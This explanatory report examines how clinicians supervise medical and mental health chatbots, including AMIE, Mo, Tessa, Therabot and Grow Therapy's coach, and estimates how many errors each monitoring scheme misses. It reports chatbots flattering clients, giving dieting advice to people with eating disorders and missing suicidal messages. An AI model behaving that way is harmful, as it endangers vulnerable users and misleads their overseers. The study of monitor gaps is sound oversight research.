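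One scripted case shows how this can happen. Amy Zhang, aged 47, has a burning pain in her stomach, and the correct diagnosis is a peptic ulcer. g-AMIE asked about her meals, weight, medicines and family history, but not about blood in her vomit. She mentioned that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding, only when g-AMIE invited her to add anything it had missed.

The clinician who interviewed the same character asked directly about blood in her vomit or stool, and the character also reported black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding. g-AMIE had asked only about changes in her bowel movements, and its closing summary doesn't mention black stools.

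The doctor could have caught another omission by reading the transcript. Amy told g-AMIE that she sometimes took ibuprofen, a painkiller that can cause ulcers, but the closing summary left this out. The message the doctor approved advised her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but not ibuprofen.

Amy's case also shows a risk of holding back advice. She had signs of internal bleeding, but telling her to go to hospital would have counted as individual advice, so the chat ended with a promise to email her instructions. The overseeing doctor added a warning to go to hospital if the vomiting returned, but a real patient would not receive it until a doctor had read the file. These interviews need an exception for emergencies, or a doctor who reviews urgent cases within minutes.

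The study's results partly answer this objection. g-AMIE covered more of the red-flag symptoms than either group of clinicians, so a doctor relying on the clinicians' histories would have had more gaps to notice. Vedadi and colleagues add that even a good clinician would not ask about every symptom on the list. The independent physicians could see from the scripts what an interview had missed. They judged that g-AMIE had gathered too little information in only four cases by the paper's main count, and in one according to its appendix. The overseeing doctors also asked for a follow-up consultation in four cases, but these may not have been the same ones.

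Those figures describe the quality of g-AMIE's interviews. To find out whether doctors notice gaps in them, researchers would have to remove an important question and its answer from some transcripts and count how many doctors ask for the missing information. Vedadi's team did not do this. Doctors might do poorly on such a test, since the unaided clinicians in Bedi's study missed about half of the omissions even though they had the source document.

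In interviews after the study, the overseeing doctors asked for ways to fill the gaps themselves, such as phoning the patient, ordering tests or calling an ambulance. They also said they would always want to check certain red-flag symptoms directly. These changes would answer much of the objection, but each call to a patient would take some of the time the design is meant to save.

### Replies that a doctor rates within 15 minutes

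A doctor who reads the chat as it happens can ask a question the AI missed while the patient is still there. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of supervision for Mo, a chatbot that the French health insurer Alan added to its medical advice service. Mo's replies, including its advice, reach the patient at once. A general practitioner (GP) must rate each reply within 15 minutes, and one of the four ratings hides the reply from the patient and requires the GP to take over. The GP can also stop Mo at any time, after which it doesn't resume. When the conversation ends, the GP must review all of it and contact the patient to confirm or correct the advice.

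Over three weeks in autumn 2024, Mo sent 1,265 messages. GPs rated 45 of them (3.6%) poor and hid 3 more, none of which caused harm. They rated 95% of the 298 completed conversations good or excellent. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation but judged no conversation dangerous overall.

The GP's first rating was due within fifteen minutes, but a typical conversation could finish in about five. Mo sent about four messages per conversation, and the median reply time was 0.2 minutes for Mo and 1.1 minutes for the patient. A GP who is slow but within the limit can still correct bad advice in the final check-in, although the patient may already have acted on it.

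The ratings also don't measure how many errors the GPs missed, because the same GPs supervised the chats and gave the ratings. Alan funded the study and employed most of the researchers. Mo's patients were also a selected group, since the system excluded the 41% of conversations that concerned insurance or administration or showed signs of mental distress.

### A hundred patients in a Boston clinic

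Google researchers and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, supervised AMIE even more closely when they first tried it with real patients in a primary care clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version of AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, so the study did not test the rule of holding advice back.

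One of seven physicians watched each chat live through a video call with a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. These supervisors had to stop the conversation in any of four situations:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The interaction with the AI caused the patient significant emotional distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
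- The patient asked to end the session.

After each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The researchers paused after the first ten patients to check that the supervision was working.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but they stepped in with remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Counting only stopped conversations would miss that, in at least the first two cases, the supervising doctor saw a reason to add something about safety.

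Zero stops in 100 conversations also doesn't rule out a fairly high risk. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 3% of those is about 43. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 conversations are too few to show that.

The patients were also easier to interview safely than a clinic's usual mix. Brodeur and colleagues excluded people who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or needed emergency care, and required participants to have a laptop or desktop computer. Two patients who had booked for other reasons had to leave the study during their chats because their real concern involved pregnancy or mental health. A clinic that used AMIE routinely would need a way to identify such patients without a physician watching. Patients also knew that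 a physician was observing them, which may have changed how they behaved.

In the study, 100 of the 114 patients who started a chat about a real complaint finished it. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who attended their appointments. In a blinded comparison, physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as highly overall as those of the clinicians who saw the patients, but they found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had more information than AMIE, including the medical record, AMIE's own output and, for in-person visits, a physical examination.

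The clinicians who saw the patients received the transcript and a summary before the visit. They returned surveys for 60 visits and reported not having had a chance to read the material for 16 of them (27%). For the other 44 visits, they found the material helpful in 75% and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, they said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more of it checking what AMIE had collected.

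In real appointments, these clinicians could ask about anything AMIE had missed, an advantage over reviewing a file. The live supervisors still warned that a doctor might rely too much on AMIE or fixate on its suggested diagnosis. Some clinicians found it inefficient to receive the transcript before their usual preparation time because they ended up reviewing the same patient more than once. Unread transcripts did not delay these appointments, but under asynchronous oversight a patient would get no advice until a doctor read the file.

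## Tessa and Therabot: two ways of supervising a mental health chatbot

A therapy chatbot answers within seconds, at any hour, so a doctor can hardly approve each message before it is sent. If the chatbot uses only prewritten replies, clinicians can approve them all before launch. Otherwise, staff can read the replies after patients receive them. The psychologists behind Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, relied mostly on approving replies in advance. The team that tested Therabot, which treats depression, anxiety and symptoms of eating disorders, read its replies afterwards. Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at Dartmouth, co-wrote a paper on Tessa's development and later led the Therabot trial.

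### How clinicians wrote and checked Tessa's replies

Tessa delivered Body Positive, a course of eight text conversations for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder. The researchers adapted it from an online program that had worked better with encouragement from a human moderator than without. Moderators cost too much for a program meant to reach the general public, so the researchers wrote replies in advance. X2AI, a company later renamed Cass, ran them on its chatbot platform. Software classified users' answers as positive, negative or unsure, which helped it select Tessa's replies.

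Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe how they checked these replies in use. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 comments. Seven members of the team read the conversations at least once a month and met to discuss the problems they found. Tessa's introduction warned users that nobody was moderating the chat in real time.

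The reviewers found that ordinary praise could reinforce an eating disorder. One user, asked for a small healthy eating goal, answered that she would not eat, and Tessa told her to give herself a pat on the back. Another said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa congratulated her on recognising a moment of confidence. The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. The new reply to the first user thanked her for thinking about the question but still didn't address her plan to stop eating.

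Each reviewer received 4,000 to 5,000 lines a month and spent at most two hours on them, or less than two seconds a line. They could read this quickly because a scripted chatbot repeats its lines. From March 2020, after many corrections, the team found only a few minor errors in 26,305 user comments. But the reviewers had no shared criteria for what to report, and nobody checked how often they agreed, so the number of problems they missed is unknown.

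Some of their corrections also caused new faults. After the team added a reminder for users who hadn't entered an ID, the command for stopping Tessa's messages broke, and one user tried repeatedly to unsubscribe before giving up. Chan and colleagues therefore recommended reading transcripts regularly, even for a finished program, since any later change could introduce a problem.

A trial then compared Tessa with a waiting list in 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. According to *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), concerns about weight and shape fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation more with Tessa than on the waiting list, at both three and six months. The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high in the Tessa group. Depression, anxiety and acceptance of the thin ideal changed no more with Tessa than on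 the waiting list. The benefit was modest, but it gave clinicians a reason to offer the program as long as it remained the version tested in the trial.

### What Cass changed and who found the fault

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that Cass gave the chatbot a "systems upgrade" that year, which included an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. Tessa could then write replies that no clinician had seen. Michigan Public carried NPR's report as *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

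On 31 March 2023, NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told its telephone helpline volunteers that the helpline would close. She wrote that NEDA would turn to Tessa, which she described as "moderated" and "fully automated". She later said the decisions about the helpline and the chatbot had been separate.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, heard about the plan and tried the chatbot in late May. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and Tessa mentioned healthy eating habits. When she asked for details, it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell pointed out that this advice might sound harmless to most people but that a focus on losing weight makes an eating disorder worse.

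Maxwell published her concerns and sent NEDA screenshots. Less than 24 hours later, on 30 May, NEDA took Tessa offline. Its notice, quoted by Fortune (2023), said the current version might have given harmful information. The psychologist Alexis Conason had also received the same kind of weight-loss advice before the withdrawal, according to Gizmodo. Gizmodo also reports Maxwell's point that outsiders could not tell how many of about 2,500 users had received such advice.

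NEDA and Cass disagree about how this happened. Their accounts below come from Michigan Public and from TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*.

| Event | NEDA's account | Cass's account |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade in 2022 | Cass never told NEDA, which would not have approved it | NEDA's contract covered the change |
| Advice to avoid "unhealthy" snacks, October 2022 | NEDA passed on screenshots from another eating disorders organisation | The text was prewritten and had nothing to do with generative AI |
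| An answer outside NEDA's guidelines, early 2023 | Thompson doesn't know which incident Cass means | The generative feature wrote it, NEDA reported it, and Cass dealt with it right away |
| Weight-loss advice, May 2023 | The arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming" | At first, Cass could not explain how "a closed system" had delivered it; later, it described the generative feature |

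Thompson was quoting Rauws when she made the "closed system" remark. It fits poorly with Rauws's later statement that Cass had added a generative feature the year before, though he may not have known at first which part of the system was at fault. The incident in early 2023 matters most to NEDA's defence because, if Rauws is right, NEDA had seen an unapproved answer months before Maxwell did. Outsiders cannot check his claim because he declined to give details, citing a user's privacy.

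Rauws said that the snack advice was part of Tessa's script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, denied that her team had written it. If both are right, the approved script already contained text from another source, and generative AI had not added it.

TheWrap also reports that NEDA blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. Maxwell's opening question could have come from any visitor, so trickery poorly explains her case. According to The Washington Times (2023), Thompson said the advice went against NEDA's policies and that NEDA was investigating with the technology and research teams. Both organisations apologised.

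The researchers had routinely read Tessa's conversations during development, but neither side described anyone doing so after the launch. Outside complaints exposed the snack advice in October and the weight-loss advice in May. NEDA acted within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots, but that was at least five months after the upgrade.

### Keeping an approval valid after an update

Fitzsimmons-Craft told NPR that the original Tessa could not "go off the rails" because her team had written all its replies. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that the chatbot was ever truly rule-based, since it contained a proprietary AI algorithm and sometimes missed negative or risky language. Chan and colleagues themselves called Tessa a hybrid. But an algorithm that only chooses among prewritten replies can at worst send the wrong one. Once Tessa could write its own, users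 could receive replies that no clinician had approved.

Responsibility was also split among the researchers, who knew which replies were safe for this group, Cass, which knew what it had changed, and NEDA, which presented the chatbot to the public. Even if NEDA's contract permitted the upgrade, that doesn't show that any clinician had tested the new replies. A safer arrangement would require the vendor to announce each new version and let the clinic keep the old one until its clinicians had rerun their test conversations.

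Such a test is more likely to expose a fault if it includes more conversations. If a new version gives harmful advice in a share *p* of conversations, *n* test conversations will expose the fault with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a fault in 5% of conversations, testers need 59 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. They need fewer if they ask the questions most likely to elicit harmful advice, such as questions about food and weight for a chatbot that talks to people with eating disorders.

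A scripted chatbot allows an even simpler safeguard. Since clinicians have approved every reply, a program can block any outgoing message that isn't on the approved list. If such a check had run independently of the vendor, it would have stopped Tessa's first generated answer without anyone having to read a transcript.

Woebot Health, which makes another therapy chatbot, tested a similar change before releasing it. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week trial in 2023 that randomly assigned 160 adults to either the scripted version of Woebot or one with generated text. Before the trial, testers tried the generative version while playing 42 invented users. During the trial, automatic filters checked each participant's message and each generated reply. If a participant's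 message suggested a risk of harm, the software offered a list of helplines instead of passing the message to the language model.

After the trial, two members of the team checked each of the 2,207 generated replies for medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. They found none, although one reply told a user with a hangover that drinking too much can mean having a good time. Satisfaction was similar in both groups. The researchers worked for Woebot Health and the trial lasted only two weeks, but it gave the company direct evidence about the change, while Tessa's clinicians had evidence only about the scripted version.

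### The Therabot trial

From the start, Therabot had no list of approved replies. Jacobson's laboratory had been developing it since 2019, using language models trained further on therapy dialogues selected by experts. The Dartmouth psychiatrist Michael Heinz, Jacobson and their colleagues published the first trial in NEJM AI in March 2025.

The trial enrolled 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. It excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. The researchers gave 106 participants access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted users every day to chat, and for another four they could continue without prompts.

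On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the Therabot group improved by 6.13 points after four weeks, compared with 2.63 in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks the figures were 7.93 and 4.22, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The Therabot group also did better on anxiety and weight concerns, by 0.84 and 0.82 standard deviations after four weeks.

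Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports average reductions among Therabot users of 51% in depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about body image and weight. People on the waiting list also improved in depression, by about half as much, so much of the 51% might have happened without Therabot. Jacobson compared the results to those of the best outpatient therapy, but no group in the trial saw a therapist.

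Therabot's effect on weight concerns was about four times as large as Tessa's. The two trials differed in length and participants, so this is weak evidence that generated conversation works better than a script. Still, it suggests that clinics might lose some effectiveness if they used only scripted chatbots because those are easier to supervise.

### When staff read Therabot's replies

Accounts of the trial differ on who supervised Therabot and how. Dartmouth writes that researchers "evaluated conversations" to check that the software followed good therapeutic practice. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the arrangement human-in-the-loop and says that clinicians supervised every reply, which could suggest that they approved replies before participants saw them. The National Elf Service specifies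 that trained staff supervised all the replies "post-transmission", so participants saw them before staff did. If a reply was inappropriate, staff contacted the participant to correct it.

None of the three accounts gives how soon anyone read a given message. Heinz said that the team had to be able to intervene "possibly right away", which describes only a readiness to act. A few hours might be soon enough to correct a poor suggestion about sleep but far too late for someone who had just written about suicide. Dartmouth reports that use rose at times such as the middle of the night, when a team without a night shift would be slowest to notice a problem.

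Therabot also had an automatic safeguard for the most urgent cases. A separate model screened messages for signs of crisis, and the app could immediately display a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line, but only if the model detected the danger.

### How often staff intervened

Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice. The safety concerns were mostly about what participants wrote, so only the 13 corrections count as known errors by the chatbot.

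A brief from Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health allows a rough estimate of the error rate. About 95% of the 106 participants with access used Therabot, and they sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in all. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000 (0.05%) and stepped in over safety about once in 1,750 messages. The true rates could differ somewhat because the brief counts participants' messages, not Therabot's replies, and one correction may have covered several replies.

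Errors were much more common per user than per message. If each correction involved a different user, staff felt they had to correct a reply to about one user in eight.

These figures also include only the errors that staff noticed. If staff caught a third of the errors, as the doctors who reviewed drafts in Biro's experiment did, Therabot made 39, or about one in 670 replies. Therabot's reviewers may have done better, since their task was to find errors, whereas the doctors also had to answer the patient. But errors were rare enough for the vigilance decrement to matter. If the 26,000 replies were spread evenly over eight weeks, Therabot sent about 470 a day, and staff corrected one about every four days.

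Jacobson said that more than 90% of replies from earlier versions had followed good therapeutic practice. If even 1% of the replies in the trial had fallen short of it, that would be about 260 replies, 20 times the number of corrections. Staff may reasonably have let minor lapses pass, or the newer version may have been far better, but we can't tell which from the 13 corrections.

Woebot's perfect record in 2,207 replies doesn't show that it was safer than Therabot. A chatbot that averaged one error per 2,000 replies would have about a one in three chance of making none in 2,207.

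### Why the trial cannot show that supervision prevented harm

Staff read the replies Therabot sent to everyone who used it in the trial, while people on the waiting list had no chatbot. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the chatbot and its supervision. It can't show whether users would have fared worse without supervision, or how much the staff's phone calls and messages contributed to the improvement. The researchers planned similar contact with both groups, but only Therabot users would have received calls or messages correcting the chatbot's replies.

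The interventions plausibly helped. Someone who has received bad medical advice is probably better off with a correction, even a late one, and a call from a clinician may matter a great deal to a person thinking of suicide. But the number of interventions doesn't measure how much harm the staff prevented, because some participants might have ignored the bad advice or already called a crisis line.

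A trial comparing supervised with unsupervised users would have to be very large. If 1% of unsupervised users came to serious harm and supervision halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few ethics committees would let researchers leave half of the participants unsupervised if those people were at risk of suicide.

Measuring how many errors the staff miss would be easier. Researchers could plant errors in invented conversations or have two people read the real ones separately. If one reader found 13 errors, the other found 12, and 8 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 13 × 12 ÷ 8, or about 20. The first reader would then have missed about a third of them. The true total would be higher if both readers tended to miss the same subtle errors. The accounts of the trial mention neither check.

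Whether a trial seems safe depends on what researchers count as an adverse event. Olisaeloka and colleagues treat the 13 corrections as reports of adverse events, but *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of another therapy chatbot, cites the same trial as having had no adverse events.

### How common human monitoring is

Most published studies of generative mental health chatbots had less supervision than the Therabot trial. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 of these studies, conducted in 11 countries between 2023 and 2025, and describe some form of continuing human involvement for seven chatbots.

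| Chatbot | Human involvement while people used it |
|---|---|
| Therabot | Staff read all replies and corrected inappropriate ones |
| Limbic Care | Clinicians monitored conversations between group therapy sessions in Britain's National Health Service |
| VCounselor | Trained counsellors supervised replies in real time during a single session |
| ExpandXR | A therapist watched the patient practise with AI characters and could stop the exercise |
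| Clare R | Moderators reviewed messages that a deliberately oversensitive filter had flagged |
| Emohaa | Moderators monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content |
| ComPeer | Researchers stayed in contact with participants |

Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot, though some teams may have monitored without reporting it, and the review includes few commercial products. The word "oversight" can also make supervision sound closer than it was. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance*, a review of chatbots for people with cancer, found some human oversight in 15 of 24 reports, but that count includes work such as checking content during development.

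Only the Woebot and Therabot studies in Olisaeloka's review reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and no study defined "adverse event". If a study did not monitor for harm, its report of no harm is weak evidence. When researchers posing as users sent suicidal messages to one chatbot, HopeBot, it responded with general reassurance and did not direct them to emergency care.

### Whether staff could read every reply at larger scale

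Olisaeloka and colleagues consider Therabot's supervision the most rigorous in their review but unlikely to scale. In MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025), Jacobson similarly says that therapy itself is hard to scale because it depends on humans.

Reading every reply may take less time than this suggests. If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each reply, 260 replies would take about 43 minutes per patient. Users spent about six hours with Therabot on average, which Dartmouth equates to eight therapy sessions, so one clinician could supervise about eight patients in the time it takes to treat one. That would be a large gain for a clinic with a waiting list, but far too small for an app with millions of users. Somebody would also still have to be on duty at night.

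Olisaeloka and colleagues favour software that flags risky conversations for people to read. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants set off at least one alert. Clinicians reviewed all the alerts promptly, and none met the threshold for a phone call. The workload was small, but the study had excluded people with suicidal thoughts, who would probably set off more alerts. Such software might also have missed Tessa's advice to cut 500 calories a day, which didn't mention self-harm and which a general filter would classify as ordinary health advice. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations could reveal such gaps.

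Heinz said in 2025 that no generative AI was ready to work entirely on its own in mental health. Since then, several American states have passed laws on the clinical use of chatbots, and Jacobson has testified before a Food and Drug Administration advisory committee. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot is in beta testing and that several trials in different clinical settings are finishing or about to start, but it gives results only from the first trial. Jacobson and Heinz have also founded a company, Therabot Labs, to release the chatbot under clinical standards for monitoring safety and outcomes. Dartmouth does not say whether staff will still read every reply.

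## Checking a sample of 350,000 coaching conversations

Therabot's staff could read every reply because only about 100 people had access to the chatbot. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects clients with more than 25,000 licensed therapists, has also offered an AI coach. Nearly 80,000 clients used it in its first five months, according to the company's white paper, *Responsible AI in mental health* (Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, 2026).

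The coach is a chatbot that clients use between therapy sessions to practise a skill, think through a quarrel or prepare for the next appointment. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, September 2026) describes how the company supervised 352,649 of these conversations over about ten months. The company chose human-on-the-loop supervision, in which software checks every conversation and clinicians read only some. It divides the work into three layers.

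### Limits and tests before launch

In the first layer, psychologists write the coach's instructions and decide what it must not do. It may not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide a client through trauma or handle a crisis. It refers clients who need any of these to their therapist or other help.

The company tests each new version of the instructions in simulated conversations, with one language model playing the client and another playing the coach. In one test, the client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are self-medicating with higher doses of a prescribed drug. According to Smalley's *Building coach*, an account from the company's engineering team, a judging model then scores the conversation on 20 points, such as whether the coach flattered the client. Staff and an outside security firm also try to trick the coach into breaking its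 rules.

These tests would have helped with Tessa, whose clinicians never examined the version that gave diet advice. But Smalley adds that the model that judges the tests also scores the coach's real conversations. If it cannot detect a fault, that fault can pass the tests and then go unnoticed in use, unless a person happens to read a conversation that contains it.

During outages, the company's fallback is to switch to another supplier's language model. The substitute needs the same tests, since two models can respond differently to the same instructions.

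### A second model checks the client's messages

The second layer works during the conversation. Each message from a client goes to two models at once. One writes the coach's reply, while the other checks for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence by a partner or a medical emergency. If it finds a serious risk, the software pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line number and notifies the therapist. For milder concerns, the coach asks questions and offers resources. For example, if a client describes fights with a partner, the coach might ask whether the client feels safe at home.

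The safety model examines what the client writes, so it offers little protection against bad advice from the coach, such as Tessa's weight-loss targets. The company would have to find such advice afterwards through the third layer.

### What the treating therapist can do

The client's own therapist also supervises the coach. The therapist can read the conversations, receive safety alerts, switch the coach off for one client or all clients, and decide whether to restore access after a pause. Grow Therapy's *Provider Resource Hub* advises therapists that the coach may be unsuitable for some clients, including those with active psychosis, a severe crisis or a poor grasp of reality.

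Therapists can read a summary and every message unless the client turns on private mode. In private mode, they see only messages that the software flags as possible safety concerns, according to Grow Therapy's *Coach*, a guide for therapists. Private mode may encourage clients to write about things they are not ready to discuss in therapy, but it also prevents the therapist from noticing a danger that the safety model has missed.

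Nobody watches the conversations live. Grow Therapy's *Use Coach in the iOS mobile app* tells clients this and warns them not to use the coach in a crisis. Scult and colleagues write that the treating therapist decides whether to reopen the coach after a pause, but Smalley says the company's clinical team can also reopen it if the safety model reacted without good reason. Some clients therefore wait less, but the person who reopens the coach may never have met them.

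### How clinicians choose what to read

In the third layer, a language model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read some of them, giving priority to those in which the safety model intervened. They also read a larger share of low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and a random sample of those the software did not flag.

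Scult and colleagues do not report how many conversations the clinicians read. The white paper refers to "a portion of all interactions", and Grow Therapy tells therapists that its staff may review messages "on rare occasions", which suggests the share is small.

The automated scores also provide the paper's only figures on whether the coach helps. Clients' language became more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations. The analysis had no comparison group, and people may sound more hopeful at the end of a chat with anyone who listens. Ramotar and colleagues call such results "early signals, not clinical proof".

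### Whether full review is really impossible

Scult and colleagues argue that having clinicians review every output does not work at this scale. The coach had about 1,160 conversations a day. If each took five minutes to read, reading them all would take about 97 hours a day. With each reviewer reading for six hours, the company would need 16 reviewers on duty every day, or about 23 full-time staff working five days a week.

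That would be expensive, but a company with 25,000 therapists could also divide the reading among them. More than half have at least one client who uses the coach. If 12,500 therapists each read their own clients' conversations, they would average 28 conversations in ten months, or 14 minutes of reading a month, though some would have far more than others. Five minutes per conversation may also be too high an estimate, since Smalley's figures average only about six messages per conversation. At one minute each, total reading time falls to 19 hours a day.

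So the number of hours does not rule out full review. Clinicians could not approve replies before delivery because the answers must be quick, but they could read them afterwards, as Therabot's staff did.

Scult and colleagues' better argument is the vigilance decrement, but they support it with research on monitoring in general and did not compare full review with sampling on the coach's conversations. The argument may also apply less to therapists than to hired reviewers, because a therapist reading what a client wrote is also preparing for the next session and knows things about the client that a hired reviewer does not.

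### What a fourfold difference leaves out

The main evidence that the software selects the right conversations is that clinicians judged conversations to be low quality about four times as often when the scoring model had flagged them as when it had not. Reviewers will therefore find more problems per hour by reading flagged conversations than by reading others.

Scult and colleagues also write that flagging captures "a substantial proportion of quality concerns". The fourfold difference cannot establish that. Suppose the software flags 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and clinicians would rate 20% of the flagged ones and 5% of the others as poor. Flagging would then catch 200 poor conversations and miss 450.

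| | Poor | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Poor conversations are four times as common in the flagged group as in the unflagged group. But the unflagged group is nine times as large, so it contains most of the poor conversations. The software did not flag 450 of the 650, or 69%.

If the software flags a share *f* of all conversations, and flagged conversations are *r* times as likely to be poor as unflagged ones, it flags *rf*/(*rf* + 1 − *f*) of the poor conversations. With *r* = 4, flagging 10% of all conversations finds 31% of the poor ones, flagging 20% finds half, and flagging 30% finds 63%.

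The ratio also doesn't determine the number of poor conversations. If the rates in the example were 4% and 1% instead of 20% and 5%, the ratio would still be four and the software would still miss 69% of the poor conversations, but it would miss 90 instead of 450.

Grow Therapy could easily fill this gap. It must have estimates of both rates, since the ratio is one divided by the other, and it knows how many conversations its software flags. Scult and colleagues publish none of these three numbers. They also don't report whether reviewers could see the automated score before giving their own. If reviewers could, automation bias may have made the ratio look better than it was.

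Clinicians were less likely to find a problem in a low-scoring conversation if the safety model had also intervened, and the reason is unclear. Scult and colleagues think the intervention had already fixed the problem in many of these conversations. The scoring model may also give a low score to any conversation that breaks off or contains distress, even when the coach did nothing wrong.

### Two faults that reviewers found

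Reviewers noticed that the safety model was sending clients to crisis resources when they described symptoms like those of a panic attack. This cut clients off from the coach in the middle of a frightening episode. Smalley writes that the company would rather frustrate a client occasionally than miss someone in danger, but the reviewers judged this response to be out of proportion. The company adjusted the thresholds in response. Scult and colleagues report fewer unnecessary interruptions with no loss in the detection of real danger, but they give no figures for either.

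The coach's other fault was taking clients' sides too readily. When clients complained about someone, it tended to accept their account instead of helping them consider their own part in the conflict. Scult and colleagues illustrate this with a mock conversation about a friend with bipolar disorder, in which the coach calls the friendship unhealthy, suggests some distance and tells the client they are "absolutely right".

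The reviewers' finding led the company to examine the coach's memory. The more of a client's earlier conversations the model received, the more closely its responses matched the client's view of other people. The company reduced the history it supplied, and the coach's scores for not flattering clients improved, again by an unstated amount. The change may have a drawback, since the coach also has less information about what the client has already tried.

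A clinician who approved replies one at a time might never have found this. Sympathy for a client who feels hurt is reasonable in any single reply, and the fault appears only when someone reads and compares several whole conversations. The panic alerts were also a pattern across clients. These cases support using samples to find common faults, since even a small sample will contain a few examples. A rare failure, such as one missed suicidal message in thousands, will probably not be in the sample.

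### How many crises the safety model misses

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* has five authors, all with ties to Grow Therapy. Three are employees, one is a Stanford researcher who advises the company, and the fifth, also at Stanford, collaborates with it on research. They do not report how many crises the safety model missed or how often it paused a conversation.

When the coach launched in April, Grow Therapy (2026) said its safety system had correctly identified 99% of potential safety concerns "in relevant conversations". It did not say how many conversations these were or how it had chosen them. To be 95% confident that a model misses no more than 1% of crises, reviewers would need to check about 300 real crises and find that the model caught every one. If one conversation in 100 contains a crisis, they would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations to find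 that many.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about another chatbot. It reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The chatbot is meant to offer a crisis line, and a separate classifier checks users' messages and displays a banner if it detects a risk.

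For the audit, another language model screened each conversation four times and flagged 800. The classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier caught only 85% of the cases in the flagged group. In 77 of the 80 conversations the classifier missed, the chatbot still offered crisis resources. It offered none in the other three, which all concerned self-harm.

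Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing how the software had classified them. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. With no failures in 600 conversations, the true failure rate is probably below 0.5%. In a service with as many conversations as Grow Therapy's, a rate of 0.5% would still mean about 1,760 failures.

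The audit also shows how clinicians' time can determine what they look for. In September 2025, a conversation went to clinicians if it was flagged in even one of the four readings. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, although they had only 276 conversations to read from a batch of 10,000. For the December batch, the company required three flags. The stricter rule probably missed few real cases, since none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags turned out to involve an at-risk user who got no help.

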